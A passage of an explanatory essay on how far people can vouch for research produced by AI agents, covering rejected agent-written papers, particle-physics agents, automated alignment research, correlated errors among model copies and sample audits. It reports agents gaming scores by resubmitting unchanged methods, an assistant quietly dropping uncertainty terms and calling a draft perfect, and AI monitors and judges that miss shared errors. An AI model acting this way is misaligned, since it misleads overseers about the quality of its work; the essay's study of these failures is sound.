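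The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The lower-scoring paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that would warn users when new data differed from the data such a model was suited to. It tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

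A calculation shows how weak the agent's argument was. If one in ten plausible approaches would work, six chosen at random would all fail with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. Even if the agent's code was perfect and anyone could reproduce its six failures, they would be weak evidence about whether a seventh approach would work.

The other paper was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. David Africa, one of the human authors, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and that one of its measures was weak and possibly circular. He also found the writing so dense and hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done. None of these faults would make a program crash or a reproduction fail.

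In Hardwig's chain, someone is accountable for each inference as well as each measurement. The agents could carry out the measurements, but they drew poor inferences and chose experiments that could not answer the question. People can test a program by comparing its output with known answers, but they need knowledge of the subject to judge whether an experiment is worth running, because they have no known answers to check that against.

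Other AI systems could supply some of this judgement. The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the humans. One remarked that the failure of six statistics "does not establish no advantage". One agent's own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues caution that because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

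The study is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Some of the team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But one experiment, repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. AI reviewers also raised objections independently, which makes it unlikely that the human reviewers were merely prejudiced.

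### An error band that looked right

Particle physicists are using AI agents for analyses that once took a team of specialists. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) cites at least ten recent papers on such agents or on tools for them. Particle physicists already test their analyses heavily against simulations and earlier measurements, so their field is a good place to see what these tests catch.

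*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) presents agents that plan, carry out and write up analyses of public collider data, while other agents review the work. One result concerns the Higgs boson's decay into two tau particles. Physicists know this decay well, so they can compare the agents' answer with earlier ones. Another is a Lund plane, a map of how energetic particles split into sprays of further particles. It uses data from LEP, a collider that closed in 2000. As far as the physicists know, nobody had made this measurement with LEP data before, which makes it more valuable but leaves them no earlier LEP result to compare it with.

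Even a known answer is a useful check only if the agent does not aim for it. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a published analysis for a proposed collider in China. The physicists gave it the goal, the conventions and the procedure, but told it not to use the published numbers as targets. Otherwise it could have adjusted its selections until the numbers agreed, and the agreement would not have been evidence that the analysis was correct.

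In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), an agent measured how closely the particles from each collision line up along one direction. It handled the data, the simulations, the corrections for blurring in the detector and the uncertainties, and kept links from its written account to the code and outputs. When numbers disagree, a physicist can trace a doubtful one to the code behind it, but still has to know whether that code makes the right correction.

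Theoretical physicists have fewer ready-made tests. In *Vibe physics* (2026), Matthew Schwartz, a professor at Harvard, describes how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation without editing any files himself. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, with an established framework and a clear goal. Claude wrote more than 110 drafts, and the paper was ready in two weeks. Duraisamy (2026) quotes Schwartz's estimate that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. Duraisamy also stresses that Schwartz directed the model closely.

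Schwartz caught a serious error in a plot that looked excellent. He had asked Claude for a band showing the uncertainty of the prediction. This kind of calculation has separate parts for the initial high-energy collision (hard), the jets of particles that emerge (jet) and the low-energy particles around them (soft). The boundaries between these parts are partly arbitrary, so physicists shift each one and see how much the answer changes. A complete calculation would not depend on the boundaries, so a large change suggests that the approximation has left out something important.

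Claude decided that the hard variations were too large and dropped them. It then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Suppose that the hard, jet and soft variations move the prediction by 8, 3 and 4 per cent. Combined as independent errors, they give an uncertainty band of about 9 per cent either way. Without the hard variations, the band is only 5 per cent. A measurement 7 per cent from the prediction would then appear to contradict the theory on Claude's plot, even though it agrees with the theory when all the variations are included.

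To notice this, Schwartz had to know which variations belonged in the band and that their size was information rather than a flaw. He then decided he had to check every step himself. He pointed out that he would also have checked everything in a first project with a graduate student. But a student would not have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect.

Other experts have caught similar substitutions. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, discuss a physicist who used GPT-5 to model how burning spreads through thermonuclear fuel. The physicist rejected cases in which the model had silently replaced a full numerical solution with a coarse approximation, and recognised when its output was still noise. They also discuss a computer scientist who corrected a false assumption in a lemma drafted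 by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Emami and colleagues conclude that without such an expert, the second collaboration would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. These accounts cannot show how many errors the experts missed.

### Choosing methods by their scores

Some AI researchers have deliberately let tests decide instead of experts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, tested them and shared results for up to 48 hours.

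Every method had to pass through several stages:

- AI monitors read the code. They rejected methods that used test data or learned from a more capable model, and methods whose code did not match their description.
- An evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It disqualified models that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
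- A further benchmark, which the agents never saw, helped decide which of the leading methods to report.
- Petri, a program that simulates difficult situations and watches for bad behaviour, then tested the chosen method. So did a trial on a larger model.

The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered. A method that raised a model's good behaviour from 40 per cent of the time to 70 per cent had covered half the distance. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root. A method that scored 0.6 on two benchmarks and zero on a third therefore got zero overall, instead of the 0.4 an ordinary average would have given. This kept the agents from succeeding on one test while ignoring another.

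The later stages matter because the best score out of many is partly luck. The agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour. If all 150 had been useless and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the best would still have appeared about 8 points better than using no method. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They did so in 26 of the 39 attempts that Chen and colleagues classed as cheating, out of 1,601 in total.

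The leading methods improved on the untrained model in all ten cases on the unseen benchmark, and the reported ones did so in almost every comparison with Petri. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had made proposals for, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after a trial.

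Nobody needed to understand why a winning method worked. Before each trial the agent wrote a short paper explaining its method and motivation, so a person could find out what it had tried. But the agent wrote the paper before it had results, and a method could win without anyone reading the paper. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in relying on fixed tests, because people with flawed judgement can miss an agent's errors on tasks that are hard to supervise. People still had to choose and validate the tests, and Ortmann would expect to find the understanding there.

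As a run went on, the agents' methods became more complicated and scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed. Some of the added complications may therefore have done nothing. The missing explanation would have been useful because the final score does not show which ones.

### What a pass predicts

The people who answer for these parts could explain very different amounts:

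| Part | Who answers for it | What that person could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's Rust code | Sumner | The design, the translation rules and the lines he compared; for much of the rest, mainly that it passed |
| The two papers written by agents | Nobody, since the reviewers rejected them | The reviewers could explain why the conclusions did not follow |
| The theoretical calculation | Schwartz | The physics of each step he checked |
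| The winning training methods | Chen and colleagues | What each method did and how it scored, but not necessarily why it worked |

Both Sumner and Chen's team mostly relied on passing checks and got good results, but it is hard to know how far those results extend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier study, gives some unusually direct evidence. Nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week.

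| Where the agents' best method ran | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation tasks they worked on | 0.97 |
| Mathematics tasks they had not seen | 0.94 |
| Programming tasks they had not seen | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | No statistically significant improvement |

The agents' second-best method made the model worse at programming. Anthropic notes that the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was simple and tested only one idea, so the failure may partly reflect the trial. But it reports that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given. It adds that people can still interpret what the agents did and why. That understanding evidently did not let them predict where the method would fail.

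Chen and colleagues' improvements transferred better, perhaps because their agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once. When agents optimised only one, the improvement did not transfer. The team also tried their approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full training. However, the agent in that experiment was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. They have not tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they warn that some dangerous behaviours may be too new or rare to have a benchmark.

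Passing tests is therefore good evidence about conditions like those tested, especially when the tests are varied and the agent has not optimised for them. Applying that evidence to other conditions requires somebody who knows which differences matter. Once Bun's engineers understood why one assertion had failed, they could search the code for every other assertion with work inside its brackets. Researchers who know only that a method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming have to run another experiment to find out where else it will fail.

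## Do many copies of one model make the same mistakes?

Copies of Claude reviewed Bun's new code, which other copies of the same model had written, and at least 19 faults got past both the reviewers and the tests. Human reviewers would have missed some faults too, but they would have learned to program in different places, so a line that looked natural to one might have looked odd to another.

Such differences help scientists find solutions as well as errors. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent tried six ways of building a detector and concluded that no such detector could exist. If a thousand copies of the agent had all tried the same six ways, the conclusion would have been no better supported.

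Two copies of a language model have the same weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Their answers differ because each copy picks its words partly at random, and because people may give them different instructions, documents or tools. A second copy can therefore catch a random mistake, such as a dropped minus sign. But if the model learned a wrong rule for converting units, a copy that reviews the work will probably apply the same rule and miss the error.

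### What a common cause does to checking

Suppose *n* checkers examine a part that contains an error, and each misses it with probability *q*. If they err independently, they all miss it with probability *q*ⁿ. Five checkers who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 100,000.

Now suppose that a fraction *β* of each checker's misses has a common cause, which makes every checker miss the error at once. The chance that they all miss it is then about

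*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ

Here *βq* is the chance of a shared miss, and the rest is the chance that every checker misses the error for a separate reason. With *q* at 10 per cent and *β* at 30 per cent, the results are:

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | Practically never | 3.0% |

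So five checkers with a common weakness miss about 3,000 times as many errors as five independent ones. A second checker helps a lot, but checkers beyond the third add almost nothing, because more checkers of the same kind cannot reduce *βq*.

A related formula applies when people average several estimates of a quantity. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times the variance of a single estimate. Averaging *m* independent estimates would give 1/*m* times that variance. The *n* estimates are therefore worth

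*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 3.3. A million copies would be worth hardly more, since the figure can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

Correlations between pairs do not settle how often a whole team fails, as Josef Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* A small example shows why. Two teams, each with checkers X, Y and Z, examine the same four errors:

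| Error | Who misses it in team one | Who misses it in team two |
|---|---|---|
| A | X, Y and Z | X and Y |
| B | X | X and Z |
| C | Y | Y and Z |
| D | Z | Nobody |

In both teams, each checker misses two errors, and each pair of checkers has exactly one miss in common. Comparing the checkers two at a time would therefore show no difference between the teams. But every member of team one misses error A, while each error is caught by at least one member of team two.

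Josef Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A common statistical model, also used in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), treats each mistake as the result of a factor that affects every language model, plus some noise specific to each one. When Chen fitted it to the correlations between pairs of language models, it predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2 per cent of the problems. Because the observed rate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Some of the 17 may also have wrong official answers, in which case any model that answered correctly was marked wrong. Still, people who measure only pairs may underestimate how often all the models fail together.

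### When shared errors help

Correlation between errors does less harm among the contributors who write the parts, and can even help. Suppose a result has 200 parts, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, and one wrong part spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the parts are sound is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If the parts always fail together, the chance is 99.5 per cent. The average number of wrong parts per result is one in both cases.

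When a result with shared errors fails, all 200 parts are wrong and nothing can be saved, whereas a result with independent errors usually has only one or two bad parts, which somebody can repair. If the shared errors come from something false that the model learned in training, every other result that depends on it may also be wrong.

Shared habits can also help parts fit together. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software produced thruster data in imperial units and another's expected metric. Copies of one model would probably have chosen the same units. It is therefore less risky for copies to write all the parts than for them to do all the checking as well.

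### Programs written apart with the same faults

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by asking several teams to write the same program, then using whichever output most of the programs produced. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

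Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested thoroughly.

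Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Four of the students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so a shared classroom does not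 explain them.

One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. Another is that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, the errors that remain after some checks are the most likely to be shared. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers supporters of N-version programming who attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that the result came from a single small program and might not extend to others.

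Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The study gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial 200 tests, and 27 of these never failed in the million that followed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Much of the expected figure comes from one very poor program. Among the Pascal programs alone, about three shared failures would be expected, and there were 419.

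Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric error. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often not the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

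In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. Taking a vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only the very poor program made, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three programs shared. None of the programs written with Codex failed, so the misunderstanding was common but not universal.

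These two experiments show that hiring programmers from different universities, or using models from different companies, is not enough to make errors independent. They do not show that AI systems share errors more than people do. Ron and colleagues also did not have one model write the program repeatedly in the same language, so they did not measure how similar the errors of identical copies are.

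### Better models, more similar mistakes

In a larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second collection of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

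Human test-takers who err would also agree more often than random guessers, because question writers choose wrong options that look plausible. Comparing models with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with chance. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers when two models came from the same company or had the same underlying design, and also when both models were accurate, even after allowing for those similarities. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them, so a user who relied on the company names would have treated their answers as independent.

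Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64 per cent of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and make the same mistake on about 1 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓). They will therefore agree on about 65 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their agreement is about 42 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues applied a refined version of this measure, which also uses the probability a model gives to each option, to 130 models. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

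Several good models can still do better than several bad ones despite this trend. Suppose that two older models each err 30 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, and two newer ones each err 5 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6. The formula for two calibrations implies that both older models are wrong on about 15 per cent of questions and both newer ones on about 3 per cent, so the newer pair is clearly better. But when one older model is wrong, the other is also wrong 51 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the newer models. A second model is therefore less useful as a check on the first in the newer pair, even though both models are more accurate.

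Similar errors also distort grading. Goel and colleagues had models judge written answers without showing them the correct ones, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent right to the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as right when another model gives it. A copy of Claude that reviews another copy's code can approve a shared mistake in much the same way.

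### Changing the prompt, the tools or the company

Studies from 2026 have measured these correlations in newer models and on tasks other than multiple-choice tests:

| What was compared | Task | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one small model | Rough estimates of quantities | 0.91 |
| Different small models | Rough estimates of quantities | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasts of events | 0.77 |
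| Leading models from different companies | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.42 |
| Different Gemini models | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.40 |
| A leading model and an open-weight model | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.07 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) estimates that, with a correlation of 0.91, 30 answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models are worth 1.65. Some models received different versions of the prompt in different runs. In six models, differences between runs accounted for up to 11 per cent of the variation in errors. Rewording the prompt therefore changed the answers somewhat, but most of the error depended on the question and stayed the same across runs.

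The forecasts come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which gives a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. That range comes from earlier research, so the people and the models probably did not answer the same questions. This makes the comparison rough, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions contain more surprises than others. The gap is still wide. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

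The figures on choosing the better answer come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Gemini models did with one another. They shared far fewer with open-weight models, which anyone can download and which were less accurate on this test. The experiment did not show why. Leading models may have learned from more similar data, or they may get the easy questions right and make errors only on the confusing ones.

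Different prompts can help more when they give copies different jobs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used 12 prompts to have one open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, look for errors in solutions to olympiad problems. One prompt told it to be extremely sceptical. Strict prompts caught more errors but also rejected more sound proofs. With the results of the prompts combined, the model missed 14 per cent of the flawed proofs, substantially fewer than with a single prompt. GPT-5.2, a more capable model, missed 5 per cent without this help. Good prompts can therefore help a model find errors it is able to recognise, but they cannot supply knowledge it lacks.

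Tools can catch mistakes that copies share, because their output need not depend on the model's judgment. An agent with the wrong idea about circles might approve another copy's program however often it reread the code. But if it tried thousands of circles of radius 6 and found one that contained all three points, that would show the program's answer was wrong. Lean's kernel provides a similar check on proofs. However, the agent has to decide to run such a test, and a copy that finds nothing suspicious may not.

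### Two proofs on one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant formulated in 1979. It concerns formulas that are easy to define but hard to calculate. For a square table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The two look almost the same, but there are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, and nobody has found one for the permanent. The conjecture implies that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent using only ordinary arithmetic operations.

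The Czech technology site Root.cz (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worked independently. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Anthropic published its proof about six hours before OpenAI, and the proofs differ in approach and in some of their parts. Both came with Lean versions. Anthropic's Lean version had passed three separately written checkers, but the company acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked the work.

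How much the agreement adds depends on what might be wrong. Suppose first that there were no Lean versions and that each written proof had a 10 per cent chance of containing a fatal error. If the errors were independent, both proofs would fail in 1 per cent of cases. If the errors were correlated at 0.42, as they are between leading models from different companies, both would fail in about 5 per cent. That correlation comes from a very different task, so it is only a guide, but a second proof would be valuable even if the errors were far from independent.

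If Lean has properly checked the steps of one proof, a second proof adds little assurance about them, but it could add more about the formal statement. Somebody could use Lean to try to prove that each company's statement implies the other's. If one company had made a mistake in its definitions, the attempt would probably fail. But it would succeed if both had made the same mistake, for example by copying a faulty definition from the same source. A person who knows the subject would therefore still have to read at least one of the statements.

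Agreement on the conclusion is weaker evidence than it seems, because most specialists already expected VP and VNP to differ. Two models that had read the specialists' papers would probably have aimed for that conclusion, and two faulty proofs would have agreed on it as readily as two good ones. The next day, OpenAI published a claim that the exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 2.25, which means roughly that multiplying two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*²·²⁵ steps when *n* is large. If Anthropic's models had reached 2.25 without seeing OpenAI's work, that agreement would be much stronger evidence, because two unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to produce the same number.

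Different routes to a theorem also give mathematicians more than one chance to understand it. But these two routes may have a lot in common. Root.cz notes that many of the new results draw on the same framework, the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions).

### Choosing checkers that differ

A checker that is less accurate but makes different mistakes can be more useful than another good one. Suppose that a leading model misses 10 per cent of errors and that its user can afford one more checker. The table borrows correlations from the studies of estimates and of judging, so it is only an illustration:

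| Additional checker | Errors it misses alone | Correlation with the leading model | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model | 10% | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| A leading model from another company | 10% | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| A weaker open-weight model | 20% | 0.07 | 2.8% |

The weaker model is the best choice here even though it misses twice as many errors. This is true only if the user follows up every objection from either checker, and a weaker model will probably raise more false objections.

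Taking a majority vote can lose the benefit of using different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right. Josef Chen found that combining models seldom beats using the best one, unless there is a way to tell which model to trust on a given question.

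In much of science, people can check a reviewer's objection without relying on a vote. If one reviewer out of 15 produces an input that makes a program fail, anyone can run the program and see that the reviewer is right, and the other 14 votes do not matter. The same goes for a counterexample to a lemma. An objection that an experiment used a poor measure is harder to settle, because someone who knows the field has to decide who is right.

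People can also create differences deliberately. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers study how their parts might fail together and then change the designs to prevent it. A laboratory could ask one agent to derive a result by algebra and another to estimate it by simulation. It could also have two people write the specification separately, because agents working from one ambiguous specification may all misread it in the same way. Ron and colleagues found an example in the rules for comparing angles, where two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers after rounding.

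Testing cannot show that very reliable checkers are independent, however different people make them. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, make this point about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one error in a million gets past both checkers, somebody would have to test them on about three million known errors, and at least one checker would have to catch each error.

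## How much can humans vouch for by checking a sample?

AI systems now produce more than people can read. OpenAI, for example, released 722 mathematics manuscripts in one day. A common proposal is that people check a sample of the parts and vouch for the rest on that basis.

Suppose AI agents compile a database of 10,000 reaction rates for a biochemist called Ines. Each rate is one part of the result. To produce one, an agent reads the papers on an enzyme, decides which measurements to trust and converts them to standard conditions. Other biologists use the rates to build models of living cells, and a typical model needs 50 rates. A person needs about half a day to repeat the work for one rate, so checking all of them would take one person more than 20 working years. Ines's group picks 100 at random, checks them and finds nothing wrong.

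Ines can vouch for those 100 rates in the way the rule requires, because someone in her group has read the papers behind each one and can say why it holds. She can only say that the agents seem to have made few mistakes in the other 9,900, so she is vouching for the process that made them and not for any particular rate. A manufacturer who tests one fuse in every hundred does the same, which is fine for customers who can replace the occasional dud. But a biologist whose model depends on rate 7,312 wants to know whether that rate is right, and Ines can only tell her how often such rates are wrong.

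Checking a sample also corrects few errors. The checkers read only 1 per cent of the database, so even if they had found errors and fixed them, they would have removed only about 1 per cent of the total.

### What 100 clean checks show

If a fraction *p* of the rates is wrong and the checkers notice every error they meet, the chance that 100 random rates are all right is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. With *p* at 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent, so a clean sample would not be surprising even if the database contained 100 wrong rates. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of *p* that gives a clean sample a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives 2.95 per cent, or about 3/100. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. By this bound, Ines's database could contain up to about 300 wrong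 rates.

Now suppose the checkers' sensitivity is 60 per cent, so they miss four errors in ten. Each check then exposes an error with probability 0.6*p*, and the bound rises to 3/(100 × 0.6), or 5 per cent, which means up to 500 rates could be wrong. Ines can't tell from the clean sample that her colleagues miss errors, because a wrong rate they missed looks the same to her as a correct one.

These error rates matter more to people who combine parts. If each rate has an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, all 50 rates in a cell model are right with probability 0.97⁵⁰, or 22 per cent. For 95 per cent of models to have no wrong rates, only about 1 rate in 1,000 could be wrong, since 0.999⁵⁰ is 0.951. Establishing this would take 3,000 checks (setting 3/*n* equal to 1/1,000) that find no errors and miss none, which is nearly seven years' work for one person. If Ines cared only about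 these 10,000 rates, she could stop at about 2,600, because she would have examined a quarter of them, but the result would not apply to the next batch.

| Errors the checkers notice | Upper bound after 100 clean checks | Chance that 50 rates are all right at that bound | Clean checks needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 22% | 3,000 |
| 60% | 5% | 8% | 5,000 |
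| 30% | 10% | 0.5% | 10,000 |

The bounds are worst cases, and the true error rate may be much lower. But they assume that every check is a separate random draw. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) found no errors among 178 claims from an AI code-review system, which would give a bound of about 2 per cent. Kwon declined to present that figure as an upper bound, because it assumes that the claims are independent and that somebody has fully judged every one. The experiment used only eight test cases. If all the claims within a case were right or wrong together, the 178 claims would amount to no more than eight independent checks, and the bound would be 31 per cent.

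### Choosing what to check

Ines can do better than a random sample by first checking the rates that most models use. Nearly every cell model includes the reactions that release energy from sugar. Suppose that 40 of the 50 rates in a typical model come from the same 100 central reactions. If her group checks those 100 perfectly and 3 per cent of the other rates are wrong, the chance that a model contains no wrong rate rises from 22 to 74 per cent, because only ten of its rates are unchecked. However, biochemists have studied the central reactions for a century, so finding no errors there is little evidence that the rates for obscure enzymes are right. She still needs a random sample of the other rates to estimate how many are wrong.

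Ines can also sort the rates by difficulty and sample each group separately, which statisticians call stratifying. Suppose 500 of the rates come from old papers that show results only as graphs, a fifth of those 500 are wrong, and all the other rates are right. A random sample of 100 from the whole database would include about five of the difficult rates, and 37 per cent of the time it would include no wrong ones. If she instead took 50 of the 100 from the difficult rates, she would almost certainly find an error.

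*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) used an AI system's votes to sort proofs in this way. The system, called Luna, judged each proof eight times, and people then examined 150 proofs from each of the groups below:

| Votes that found no error | Share of all proofs | Share of the group with a substantive error | The group's flawed proofs, as a share of all proofs |
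|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 2.4% |

A reviewer would find four times as many flawed proofs per hour by checking those with one dissenting vote as by checking the unanimous group. But the unanimous group is so much larger that it contains more flawed proofs in total (the last column multiplies the two before it). Anyone who checked only the doubtful proofs would miss the flawed ones in the unanimous group.

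*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes checking a sample of research for whether people understand it instead of whether it is correct, which comes close to testing the rule directly. Auditors would choose pieces of an AI laboratory's research, some because they look risky and some at random, and question the people responsible. Those people would have to explain the design, code and results without help from AI, and at least one of them would have to understand each important aspect.

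If a quarter of the pieces of work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, because 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is 0.992. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to follow warning signs as well as sampling at random. They aim to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and 17 audits are enough for that but not for certifying a laboratory. The work of a laboratory that passed all 17 might still include up to 16 per cent that nobody there understood.

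All these plans depend on the checkers' sensitivity, which Ines can measure by planting errors. She could alter 50 rates she knows to be right, mix them with the rates her colleagues are about to check, and count how many of the altered ones they catch. If they catch 30, their sensitivity is about 60 per cent, although with so few planted errors it could be anywhere from 45 to 74 per cent.

Like Lena's simulated decays, the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI systems reviewed short programs with one planted bug each. Their success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and on whether the code alone revealed the bug. One program charged everyone the same rate of tax instead of using brackets, and the bug was visible in the arithmetic. But a program that divides an insurance premium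 by 365 looks correct to anyone who doesn't know that this insurer counts the actual days in the year. If Ines plants only arithmetic slips, she won't learn how well her colleagues spot a badly chosen measurement.

### Mistakes that many parts share

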